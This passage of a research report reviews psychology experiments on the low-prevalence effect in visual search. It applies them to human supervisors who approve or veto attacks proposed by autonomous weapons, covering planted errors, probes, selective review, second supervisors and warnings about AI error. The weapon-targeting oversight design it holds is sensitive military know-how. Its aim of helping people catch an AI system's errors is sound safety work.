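Laboratory experiments test the effect on detection more directly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a threat, and got no feedback. Ten times during the search, they also checked a burst of 40 extra bags. Half of these contained a threat, and the volunteers learned after each bag whether they were right. With the bursts, they missed no larger a share of the rare threats than of the common ones.

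False alarms rose as well, and sensitivity stayed about the same, so the volunteers had mainly become willing to report a threat on less evidence. They also had to search 400 extra bags, containing 200 threats, to get better at finding 20 rare ones. Still, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together, and only the bursts raised detection of rare targets.

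Chen and Howe mention that people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. So some kinds of planted errors may not help a weapon's supervisor catch real ones.

Bursts also work on trained professionals. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the newly trained TSA officers improved in the block where threats were common and kept that improvement in the last block, when threats were rare again. Chen and Howe add that sensitivity also rose, both among these officers and among cytologists, who check cell samples for cervical cancer, in a similar study. But they cite other experiments in which the effect of a burst wore off within a few dozen trials.

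Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout the search. They compared this with an Australian practice in which two people read every mammogram. In their alternative, only one person searched each test image at first, and the volunteers used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the volunteers about the extra images and their purpose, because they assumed that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

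When the target was a letter T in a noisy picture, planting seemed to raise both hits and false alarms and may have improved sensitivity a little. In a second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour and that people easily confused with the background. False alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

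Only about 14 people did the initial searches in each experiment, and the two arrangements had different rules for reviewing flagged images, so planting may not explain the whole difference. The results with fuzzy discs are probably more relevant to weapons, because the objects that a good classifier misidentifies tend to look like valid targets.

### Scattered probes

Becker and colleagues tested something closer to threat image projection by scattering single planted cases, which they call probes, among the ordinary ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched displays of 12 letters for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and the students got no feedback on these. Every student did this once without extra displays and once with 50. About half of the students saw the extra displays in a burst in the middle, and half of these displays contained a T. The rest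 saw them as scattered probes, all of which contained a T. After each extra display, the screen showed whether there had been a T and, if so, where.

Both kinds of help improved students' detection of Ts in the ordinary displays by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout. Scattered probes have practical advantages over a burst because each takes only a few seconds and managers can see how performance changes during a shift.

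In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets, a T and an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each one. The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more its detection improved. Detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in them, even though the students were looking for it throughout.

The researchers then tracked the eyes of 32 students to find out why. This time 80% of the probes contained one target and 20% the other. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The probes led students to look first at letters that resembled the commonly probed target, and the share of targets that they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The probes did not make students look at more letters before giving up, or noticeably reduce the number of targets that students looked at and rejected.

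If probes work mainly by guiding where people look, they may help less when the supervisor's console already marks the object under attack. Such a supervisor typically misses an error by looking at the object and accepting the weapon's wrong label, and the probes had no clear effect on such misses. Probes could still help when the evidence lies outside the marked area. Supervisors might also learn from them which details to check first, such as whether a supposed tank has wheels.

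The fourth experiment tested whether feedback on the probes matters. Of 81 students, 43 got feedback and 38 did not. Across both groups, detection of the commonly probed target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain did not clearly depend on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. Detection of the other target improved slightly, but only with feedback. This may be because students missed about 30% of the probes, and those who got no feedback never learned that these had contained a target.

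Students in the feedback group also found more targets overall, 75% compared with 68%. Becker and colleagues suggest that feedback may have motivated them. But these averages include the block without probes, in which neither group got feedback, so the students in the feedback group may have been better searchers to begin with.

The gains were modest given how many probes were planted. A quarter of the displays in the fourth experiment's probe block were probes, and students still missed about a fifth of the targets they had practised most. False alarms did not rise in any of the four experiments. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that probes may improve sensitivity, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate it. They call for tests with harder judgements, where false alarms could rise more easily, as they did with Chen and Howe's fuzzy discs.

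### Why feedback on planted cases helps

These results can be reconciled with the finding that feedback after every answer makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Feedback after every answer teaches people that targets are rare, whereas feedback given only during bursts or on probes comes from cases in which a target was likely. Caruso and colleagues explain Wolfe's bursts this way, arguing that the volunteers estimated prevalence from the displays with feedback and kept the same expectation when the feedback stopped.

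Schwark and colleagues achieved something similar by deception. After 20% of the displays where volunteers had correctly answered "no", the researchers told them they had missed a target. The volunteers then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

A weapon's console could apply this idea honestly by explaining each planted error as soon as the supervisor responds, without congratulating the supervisor on every routine approval. Some crews would still get feedback from watching an attack's result. Reporting invented misses, as Schwark and colleagues did with volunteers, would be riskier with a weapon crew, because a crew that found out would have reason to doubt genuine warnings.

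### How many errors a measurement needs

Even if planting did nothing for detection, an armed force would need it to measure the catch rate of a supervisor whose weapon rarely errs. The usual formula for the number of errors, n, that a tester must observe is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

Here r is the catch rate and m is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Because n is largest when r is 50%, that is a sensible assumption when nobody knows the true rate. With r at 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96. The table shows how long it takes to collect 96 errors if a supervisor reviews 120 engagements an hour.

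| Source of errors | Engagements to review | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 8,000 |
| Real errors, 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 | 800 |
| Planted errors, 1 in 100 | 9,600 | 80 |
| Planted errors, 1 in 20 | 1,920 | 16 |

The rows for real errors also depend on someone finding out what the weapon was really aiming at in every engagement, because otherwise the testers won't know which 96 were wrong. They don't have to find this out for planted errors, because they already know which cases they planted.

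A measured catch rate holds only for the prevalence of errors in the test. If an armed force plants errors in 1 of every 20 engagements for a week and then stops, the measured catch rate will probably be too high for the weeks that follow. If it keeps planting them at the same frequency, supervisors keep working under test conditions, and the catch rate stays useful as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The force could instead have 96 supervisors each review 1,000 engagements with a single planted error. This takes each person about eight hours and gives an average catch rate for errors that really are rare, but it shows almost nothing about any individual supervisor.

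A short test with common errors can still help to choose supervisors. In the study of individual differences, 141 students searched for a T that was present in 50% of trials in one condition and 10% in the other. Students who did well in the first condition also tended to do well in the second (the correlation was 0.67). But the average score, calculated as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, fell from 56% at 50% prevalence to 40% at 10%, so an armed force that used scores from the short test as a forecast would overestimate how well its supervisors would detect rarer errors.

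*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to measure how well experts check an AI's work. The AI scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored the videos themselves, then reviewed the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's 120 scores by at least two points, and 26 of these changes turned out to be valid tests. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

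The reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors and disputed 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so the overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to plant. A tester who filled a weapon's queue with obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a tank, could record a high catch rate even if supervisors would miss subtler errors. The researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores, so the study also can't show how many errors the reviewers would have caught if errors had been rare.

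The reviewers seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. A test for weapon supervisors should therefore count the attacks they stop rather than the ones they say they doubted. Recognising the mistake also did not lead to a prompt cease-fire in the USS Gettysburg incident.

### Planting errors in a weapon's queue

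An armed force could plant known errors among the attacks that a supervisor of several drones is asked to approve. It could take them from a library of recorded engagements, drawn mainly from trials and exercises, in which it knows what each target was. The most valuable recordings would show mistakes the weapon really made. Simulation could supply mistakes too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as an attack on an ambulance.

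Replaying a whole recording should look more convincing than pasting a false object into live video. Some airport systems already combine images of threats and bags in advance and check each image before using it. They can do this only where screeners can't see the actual bag. A drone operator is in much the same position, seeing the scene only through sensors. The recording would still have to match the weather, the map and the radio traffic, because an operator would notice a truck on dry ground on a snowy day.

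The queue should also include replays of correct engagements. If every replay were an error, a supervisor who noticed any sign of a replay would know to veto it without examining the object. Correct replays also let testers measure wrong vetoes, which is hard to do with live cases. Testers would need roughly 750 correct replays to estimate a wrong-veto rate of about 2% to within one percentage point.

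The most important part of the design is a lock that keeps the weapon from firing on a replayed case. The weapon could give each live target a code that soon expires, and fire only when an approval includes a current code. A recording would have an old code or none, so approving it would not fire the weapon, even if the software that tracks the tests failed. The lock should have no other function, unlike the launcher setting that Patriot crews relied on before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003.

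In the veto form, a replay must never enter the weapon's list of targets. It could appear only on the supervisor's display, which would have to show a convincing attack if the supervisor did nothing. The software could also mistake a live missile for a replay, and a ship's gun may then fail to fire at it.

How many errors to plant depends on how reluctant supervisors are to intervene. Suppose a supervisor with a d′ of 2 treats a missed error and a wrong veto as equally bad, while the commander considers a missed error 100 times worse than a wrong veto. If the weapon errs once in 1,000 engagements, this supervisor catches fewer than 1% of its errors. If planting errors leads the supervisor to act as though the weapon erred in 1 engagement in 20, the catch rate rises to 32%. In 100,000 live engagements, the supervisor would then catch 32 errors and stop about 670 correct attacks, which the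 commander would accept.

The same amount of planting would be far too much for a supervisor who already shares the commander's priorities. That supervisor would catch 97% of errors instead of 44%, but would also stop 43% of correct attacks. A commander could start with a few planted errors, track how often the supervisor vetoes correct replays, and plant more only while the extra errors caught are worth the extra correct attacks stopped.

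The choice of errors matters as much as their number, because Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target that never appeared in the probes. The library should cover different kinds of evidence, such as an object with the wrong shape, a school bus parked beside a valid target, or a track for a missile that doesn't exist. If it covers ten kinds equally, each will make up only a tenth of the planted errors, so the gain for each may be small. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples might improve detection of a whole category, such as weapons in baggage, but they did not test this.

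### Risks of planting errors

Testers can plant only the kinds of failure they have imagined. Few trainers, for example, would have thought to pair a false missile track with a nearby friendly jet, as happened in the loss of the F/A-18. A high score on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of how well crews would catch new kinds. Testers could roughly estimate the difference by holding back a few kinds of error and planting each only once, without warning. If crews catch 80% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, 30% is the better forecast for a failure that nobody foresaw.

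Crews may also take a real error for a test. With 50 planted errors for every 1,000 live engagements and a weapon that errs once in 1,000, about 98% of the errors that appear on the screen are planted. Even if the supervisor stops the attack, they may then relax and fail to warn other crews who are about to attack the same friendly aircraft. To prevent this, the console could identify a test within a second of the supervisor's response, and crews could treat every case as real unless the console identifies it as a test.

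Planting errors would not make a perfectly rational supervisor who cared only about real harm any more willing to intervene, because missing a planted error hurts nobody. The lower chance that any given error was real would exactly offset the larger number of errors. Planting changes such a person's behaviour only if missing a planted error has consequences for them, such as retraining or embarrassment, or if catching one brings a reward, as Yin and colleagues propose. Real people may respond anyway, since Chen and Howe's volunteers became readier to report targets even though they knew that many were fake. But those tests put no lives at risk, so the volunteers had less reason to treat real and planted targets differently.

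Supervisors will probably veto more valid attacks if the weapon's mistaken targets closely resemble valid ones. Letting supervisors hold an attack for a second opinion would make these wrong vetoes less harmful, provided that the reviewer is quick and the weapon can wait. When it can't wait, as when a ship is under missile attack, a commander may reasonably decide that any rise in wrong vetoes is too dangerous.

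Tests also take up the supervisor's time during live operations. A 30-second replay could delay a real decision or, where attacks proceed unless vetoed, let a wrong one go ahead. The software could stop planting errors whenever a live engagement is waiting, but the scores would then leave out the busiest periods, when people tend to catch fewer mistakes. Performance under that pressure is safer to measure in a simulator.

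Simulators could also give the crew of a ship's gun a burst of frequent errors just before a watch. The effect of such bursts has a known limit of a few dozen trials, but it is unclear how that applies to a crew that may go days without an engagement. The effect might last until the first attack, because the crew has seen nothing to change its expectations, or it might fade within hours.

None of these trials involved weapon crews, and they don't show whether any armed force has planted errors in a live review queue. A first trial with crews could take place entirely in a simulator. Two groups would supervise the same very reliable weapon, but only one would get planted errors. Both would then face a few rare errors unlike any of the planted ones, and the testers would compare how many each group caught and how often each wrongly vetoed the weapon.

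## Trials of training, changed instructions and selective review

Planted errors take up supervisors' time and can make them stop more attacks that were correct. Psychologists have tried many other ways to help people find rare targets. Several aimed to make people search longer or more thoroughly, and these have mostly failed.

### Making people take longer

Jeremy Wolfe's group gave volunteers "speeding tickets" for fast answers. The volunteers slowed down, but Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that their accuracy, sensitivity and criterion did not change. The volunteers may have decided as early as before, then waited to press the key until they would no longer get a ticket. The five-second minimum that ARI wants before a lethal engagement could fail in the same way, because it gives supervisors time without making them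 use it.

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, had volunteers look for a T among Ls, showing them half of the letters first and the rest a second later. The volunteers still missed far more Ts when 2% of displays contained one than when 50% did, and splitting the display brought no benefit.

Rarity can cause misses even when people do not cut their searches short. In *No stone unturned* (2026), volunteers rotated virtual cubes, looking for a T on one of the sides. They missed more Ts when only 10% of trials contained one, yet they spent as long on the empty trials as volunteers for whom Ts were common.

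One kind of waiting did reduce misses in an experiment where 40 students searched displays for a letter T. Half the students had a "yes" key and a "no" key. The other half had only a key for reporting a T, and otherwise waited for the display to disappear. The researchers timed the displays to suit each student's pace, averaging about three and a half to four seconds. When 5% of displays contained a T, the students with two keys missed 31% of the Ts and those with one key missed 12%. False alarms were very rare in both groups. The two-key group's miss rate rose from 24% in the first half of the session to 37% in the second, while the one-key group did not get worse.

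This arrangement resembles the veto form with a fixed countdown. The countdown has to be long enough, because the one-key group did not clearly miss fewer of the rare Ts in an earlier version that showed each display for two to three seconds. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from extra time and how much from having no "no" key, though the results with speeding tickets suggest that time alone does little. The session also took 57 minutes instead of 37.

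### Showing people where they have looked

People often miss rare targets because they never look at them, so an eye tracker might help by showing which areas they have not yet searched. Peltier and Becker tested this with 369 students. Most of the students looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures, 10% of which contained him.

In the first version, each picture started out dim, and each section brightened when the student looked at it. Students with this feedback found Waldo 76% of the time, compared with 65% for students without it, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. But when the program instead dimmed the sections that students had already looked at, they found him 53% of the time, compared with 66% without feedback. Brightening the sections in a fixed order, which needs no eye tracker, also made detection worse. With Ts and Ls in place of Waldo, eye-tracking feedback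 made no clear difference.

Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments with 109 people. Only one showed a benefit from the feedback, and it disappeared when they repeated the design with targets that appeared more often. Even in that one experiment, the feedback pointed to the target's location on only about 8% of the displays that had a target, and people did no better on those, so the benefit was probably due to chance.

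Training people to look differently has also had disappointing results. *An investigation of feed-forward and feedback eye movement training* describes a virtual-reality room-clearing exercise in which some participants watched replays of their own eye movements. They came to look at fewer places for longer, as experts often do, but their performance did not measurably improve. These results count against using eye tracking to guide a weapon's supervisor, although it could still alert a commander when a supervisor has stopped looking.

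Video recording may help more. Becker and colleagues cite a study by Miyazaki in which recording people as they searched improved their detection overall. They list it among the failures because it did not reduce the gap between rare and common targets. An armed force would still find it useful, because a higher catch rate saves lives even if the gap remains.

### Adding a second supervisor

Laboratory studies have had mixed results on whether two searchers reduce the low-prevalence effect, but hospitals have tried two readers on a large scale. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports results for 28,636 women. Two readers found 148 cancers and recalled 1,366 women. One reader alone would have found 137 cancers and recalled 1,322 women. The second reader found 11 more cancers with only 44 more recalls, partly because the readers settled their disagreements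 before recalling anyone. But the hospital paid for about 2,600 extra readings per additional cancer.

A second supervisor could catch errors that the first misses. Suppose two supervisors oversee the weapon that errs once in 1,000 engagements, and either can stop an attack. Each has a d′ of 2 and uses the best criterion for a cost ratio of 100. If their impressions vary independently, then over 100,000 engagements they would together catch 69 of the 100 errors and stop about 3,120 correct attacks. One supervisor using the same criterion would catch 44 errors and stop about 1,570 correct attacks. To catch 69 errors alone, that supervisor would have to stop about 6,500 correct attacks.

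Two people looking at the same grainy picture will make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Giving them different jobs may help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) cites work by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type. One supervisor could check whether the weapon has labelled the object correctly, while the other looks for civilians around it.

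### Asking which object looks most suspicious

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a change of instructions that Taylor and colleagues called similarity search. People picked the object most similar to the target in every display, even when the target was absent, instead of saying whether it was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed strong low-prevalence effects under the usual instructions and no detectable effect under the new ones, which required no training.

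The likely reason is that the new question removes the two decisions that rarity affects. People never have to conclude that nothing is there, so they have no reason to quit early. They also don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, because they only compare the objects.

In practice, someone has to decide what to do about the chosen object. As Becker and colleagues point out, a screener who picked the most gun-like item in every bag would in effect raise a false alarm for every harmless bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*. People clicked on the most T-like object among near-Ts and then said whether it was a true T. When true Ts were rare, people were less likely to identify one as a T, even after clicking on it.

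The same thing happened with road videos. People clicked on the most hazardous place in each video and then said whether a driver would need to respond. They found hazards equally well whether these were rare or common, but more often dismissed the rare ones. A similar problem arises in tasks that involve no search. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, describe how people comparing pairs of fingerprints more often accept a non-matching pair as a match when non-matches are rare.

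A weapon's supervisor usually has one marked object to judge, so an equivalent instruction would be to name the strongest sign that this target is wrong. Every engagement has some answer, such as wheels where a tank should have tracks, or a bus parked nearby. The supervisor would have to look for evidence against the label each time, and the road videos suggest that people can keep doing this when errors are rare. But the supervisor would then have to decide whether the sign was serious enough to stop the attack, and that is the decision where the effect returned. After several hundred correct engagements, the supervisor might also start entering "poor image" every time.

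A supervisor could also compare 20 planned strikes at a time and send the most doubtful one to a second team for a yes-or-no decision. If one of the 20 is an error and the supervisor has a d′ of 2, the supervisor has a 56% chance of choosing it. Over 100,000 engagements, the second team would receive 5,000 cases containing 56 of the 100 errors. Because the supervisor always sends one strike from each group, the supervisor has no criterion that could become stricter over time. The second team's criterion still could, but the team works at a prevalence of 1.1% instead of 0.1%. This method could suit strikes planned hours ahead, but not a ship's gun defending against missiles, because the crew has no time to collect 20 cases and compare them.

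### Emphasising misses and rewarding rare finds

Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram task in which Kunar and colleagues gave volunteers exaggerated feedback about their misses after each block of images. The volunteers became so ready to report cancer that the low-prevalence effect reversed. This was a stronger effect than Schwark and colleagues produced with false messages about missed targets.

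Truthful feedback about misses seems to be less effective. Song and Wolfe's drivers, told only about their real misses, still became less willing to report hazards when hazards were rare, perhaps because they had few misses to be told about. Most of the benefit may therefore depend on the exaggeration, which an armed force could not keep up for long without losing its crews' trust. If the feedback overcorrected, supervisors would also stop more correct attacks.

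Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran four online experiments with 36 people in each. Volunteers looked for any of three targets under a time limit and earned points that bought entries in a £25 lottery. When rarer targets were worth more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets were worth the same. But a target's rarity still influenced the search more than its points did.

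Earlier studies conflict on whether rewards help people detect rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite one by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which higher rewards restored detection, and two others with contradictory findings. Rewards can also work partly by shifting the criterion. In one set of experiments, people who could earn a reward were more willing to answer "yes" and slower to conclude that nothing was there.

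Signal detection theory can be used to set the rewards. If a supervisor gains 100 points for each error caught and loses one for each wrong veto, the criterion that earns the most points is also the best one for a commander who considers a missed error 100 times as bad as a wrong veto. But points can be awarded only when it is known which engagements were errors, so in practice most of the rewards would be for planted errors.

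### Choosing people who search well

People differ widely in how well they find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Schwark and colleagues in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

The individual-differences study looked for quick tests that could identify good searchers. Five measures together explained just over half the variation in how well students found rare Ts. They were visual working memory (how much a person can hold in mind after a brief look), sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and performance in a search for common Ts. Higher scores went with more hits but not more false alarms, which suggests better sensitivity and not just a looser criterion.

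Most of this predictive power came from the search for common Ts, which accounted for about 45% of the variation by itself. An armed force could therefore leave out the personality questionnaire and lose little accuracy in its predictions. Students who searched longer before answering "no" tended to find more rare Ts (a correlation of 0.79).

This kind of patience matters less when the console already marks the object. A better selection test would show candidates real recordings of a weapon's proposals, including some mistakes, and count both the errors they catch and the correct proposals they veto. Selection also doesn't stop a good supervisor from getting worse after months with a reliable weapon.

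### Warning people that the machine errs

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to act as doctors and classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right for 50 and wrong for the other 10, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third got no figures.

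| What the students read | Errors on the ten misleading samples | Errors on similar samples after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figures | 29% | 19% |

The first two messages contain the same information, but the one about errors seemed to protect people more. That comparison is uncertain because the only clear difference was between the first and third groups, on the last five of the ten misleading samples. The warning did not noticeably worsen people's performance on the samples where the AI was right.

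Students who got no figures estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either other group's estimate. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes but still followed it when it was wrong. So supervisors may know a weapon's error rate and still fail to act on it in a particular case.

In a second experiment, a general warning without percentages also helped. In a third, the warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

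These errors were far more common than a reliable weapon's, and an accurate warning about errors becomes less alarming as the weapon improves. Telling a supervisor that 0.1% of proposals are wrong could well strengthen the low-prevalence effect, as announcing the share of blast cells did in the blood-cell experiments. Describing the errors might be more useful than giving a percentage. For example, Patriot crews who knew which mistakes the system had made in tests would have had a specific reason to question the label "anti-radiation missile". Asking Matzen and colleagues' workers to look for software errors also led them to reject more of those errors.

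### Training people to hold back

In Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015), volunteers who practised withholding responses shot fewer civilians in simulations. Such practice suits supervisors who must approve attacks at a fast pace, when habit can lead to hasty approvals.

Practice at holding back offers little for the veto form, in which the supervisor has to act when the weapon is wrong. It might even make a hesitant supervisor slower to press "stop". It also wouldn't help a supervisor who has looked at a truck and believes it is a missile launcher. A shooter in a simulation can usually see that a civilian is unarmed, so the difficulty there is mostly in not firing.

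### Reviewing only the doubtful engagements

These remedies are all meant to help a supervisor who reviews every engagement catch more errors. Under selective review, software sends the supervisor only the engagements it rates as doubtful, so that errors make up a larger share of what the supervisor sees.

Suppose a weapon makes 100 errors in 100,000 engagements, and its software flags 2% of the engagements, which contain 80% of the errors. The supervisor then reviews 2,000 cases containing 80 errors, so prevalence rises from 0.1% to 4%. The other 98,000 engagements, containing 20 errors, go ahead without review. The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming an ideal supervisor with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 100.

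| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors stopped, out of 100 | Correct attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100,000 | 44 | about 1,570 |
| Review only flagged cases | 2,000 | 77 | about 740 |
| Stop every flagged attack, with no supervisor | 0 | 80 | 1,920 |

Selective review stops more errors and fewer correct attacks than reviewing every case, with a fiftieth of the work. Ignoring the other 98,000 cases loses little, because errors among them are so rare that an ideal supervisor who reviewed them all would catch only about three of the 20 and would stop about 160 correct attacks.

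The last row shows how much of this benefit comes from the flag itself. The supervisor mainly helps by letting through about 1,180 correct attacks that the flag alone would have blocked. Even that is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that flagged objects look no stranger to the supervisor than any others. If they look odd to people too, the supervisor's d′ on them will be lower. At a d′ of 1, the ideal supervisor would stop more than 80% of the correct attacks under review, and would do barely better than a rule against attacking anything flagged.

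The flag in this example is also much better than the supervisor at telling errors from correct engagements. It picks out 80% of the errors and under 2% of the correct engagements, a d′ of about 2.9. If the flagged cases included only 30% of the errors, the supervisor would catch about 27 of the 100, fewer than if they reviewed every case. With 2% of cases flagged, selective review does less harm overall than full review only if the flagged cases include more than about 37% of the errors.

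So the method works only if the software's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. A classifier that mistakes an object for a valid target may do so with high confidence. ARI warns about confident errors of this kind on unfamiliar inputs, and they would go through without human review. A confidence flag might also have missed the British Tornado, since the aircraft met Patriot's criteria for a missile.

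Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a form of selective review with students at a simulated subway checkpoint. In one condition, the software hid every bag it classified as safe, and the student checked the rest. With 90% accurate software, hiding bags raised the share of reviewed bags that contained a forbidden item from 30% to 79%, but one in ten forbidden items was in a hidden bag. Students with this software rated the arrangement highest for trust. Those with 70% accurate software called it unacceptable and wanted to check every "safe" bag themselves.

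Zhou also tried leaving all the bags visible and adding two labels for cases in which the software was less confident. With 90% accurate software, students who saw the extra labels had a sensitivity of 1.87, below the 2.56 of the software alone. Students who saw only "Danger" and "Safe" labels did slightly better than the software. This suggests it may be safer to use the software's confidence to choose cases for review than to display it on every case. But the trial had only six students at each level of accuracy, so the result needs repeating.

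Zhou set the confidence levels in advance, so the experiment can't show whether real software is less confident when it is wrong. In the 90% condition, a forbidden item turned up in one of every 57 bags labelled "Safe" and in two of every nine labelled "Possible safe". Testers would need about 62 real errors to check whether a weapon flags 80% of its errors, give or take 10 percentage points. At one error per 1,000 engagements, they would have to establish the true identity of the object in about 62,000 engagements.

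Flags can also come from outside the classifier. A second program using a different sensor could flag any object that it and the classifier identify differently, and the system could use a map to flag anything near a hospital. Such checks can catch errors that the classifier made with full confidence. But the console should probably not emphasize the reason for the doubt too strongly. In one search experiment, people given a usually reliable marker stopped looking early when it pointed to the wrong place, and missed more targets elsewhere.

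Selective review also leaves the supervisor with long waits. A weapon that proposes 120 attacks an hour would send only two or three to the console, which leaves about 25 minutes for each, and a flagged error would arrive about once every ten hours. The supervisor's mind could wander even more than before. Someone would also have to accept that 98% of attacks no longer get a human review. A commander could partly address this by requiring approval for the flagged attacks and keeping a veto over the rest, but the supervisor would then have less time for the flagged ones.

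### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the case is for trying each with weapon crews, considering both the evidence and the drawbacks.

| Remedy | Evidence | Wrong vetoes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select good searchers | Good for letter searches | No increase seen | A short test per candidate |
| Add a second supervisor | Large hospital study; mixed laboratory results | Small increase if disagreements are discussed | Doubles the reviewing |
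| Warn about specific errors | Three related experiments with common errors | No increase seen | Minutes |
| Fixed viewing time with only a "stop" key | One small study | No increase seen | About half as much again |
| Review only flagged cases | Mostly calculation | Could fall | Large saving |
| Train people to hold back | One shooting simulation | Unknown | Several training sessions |
| Reward rare finds | Conflicting | Probably increase | Little, apart from planting errors |
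| Exaggerate misses | Strong shift in criterion | Large increase | Little |
| Name the most suspicious sign | Effect returns with a yes-or-no decision | Unknown | Some for every engagement |
| Forced delays, split displays, gaze feedback | Repeated failures | Little change | Often longer |

Selection ranks first because it takes few resources and seems to raise sensitivity, so it should help at any criterion. Warnings have weaker support, but they take so few resources that an armed force could use them before the evidence improves. Selective review could move to the top or bottom of the ranking, depending on how a particular weapon's flags perform in testing. Exaggerated feedback has a strong effect but ranks low because a commander who wants a looser criterion can use planted errors to get one honestly.

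The order changes when a weapon must fire within seconds. The crew of a ship's gun has no time for a second opinion or a longer look, so the remaining options are selection, warnings and training before the watch begins.
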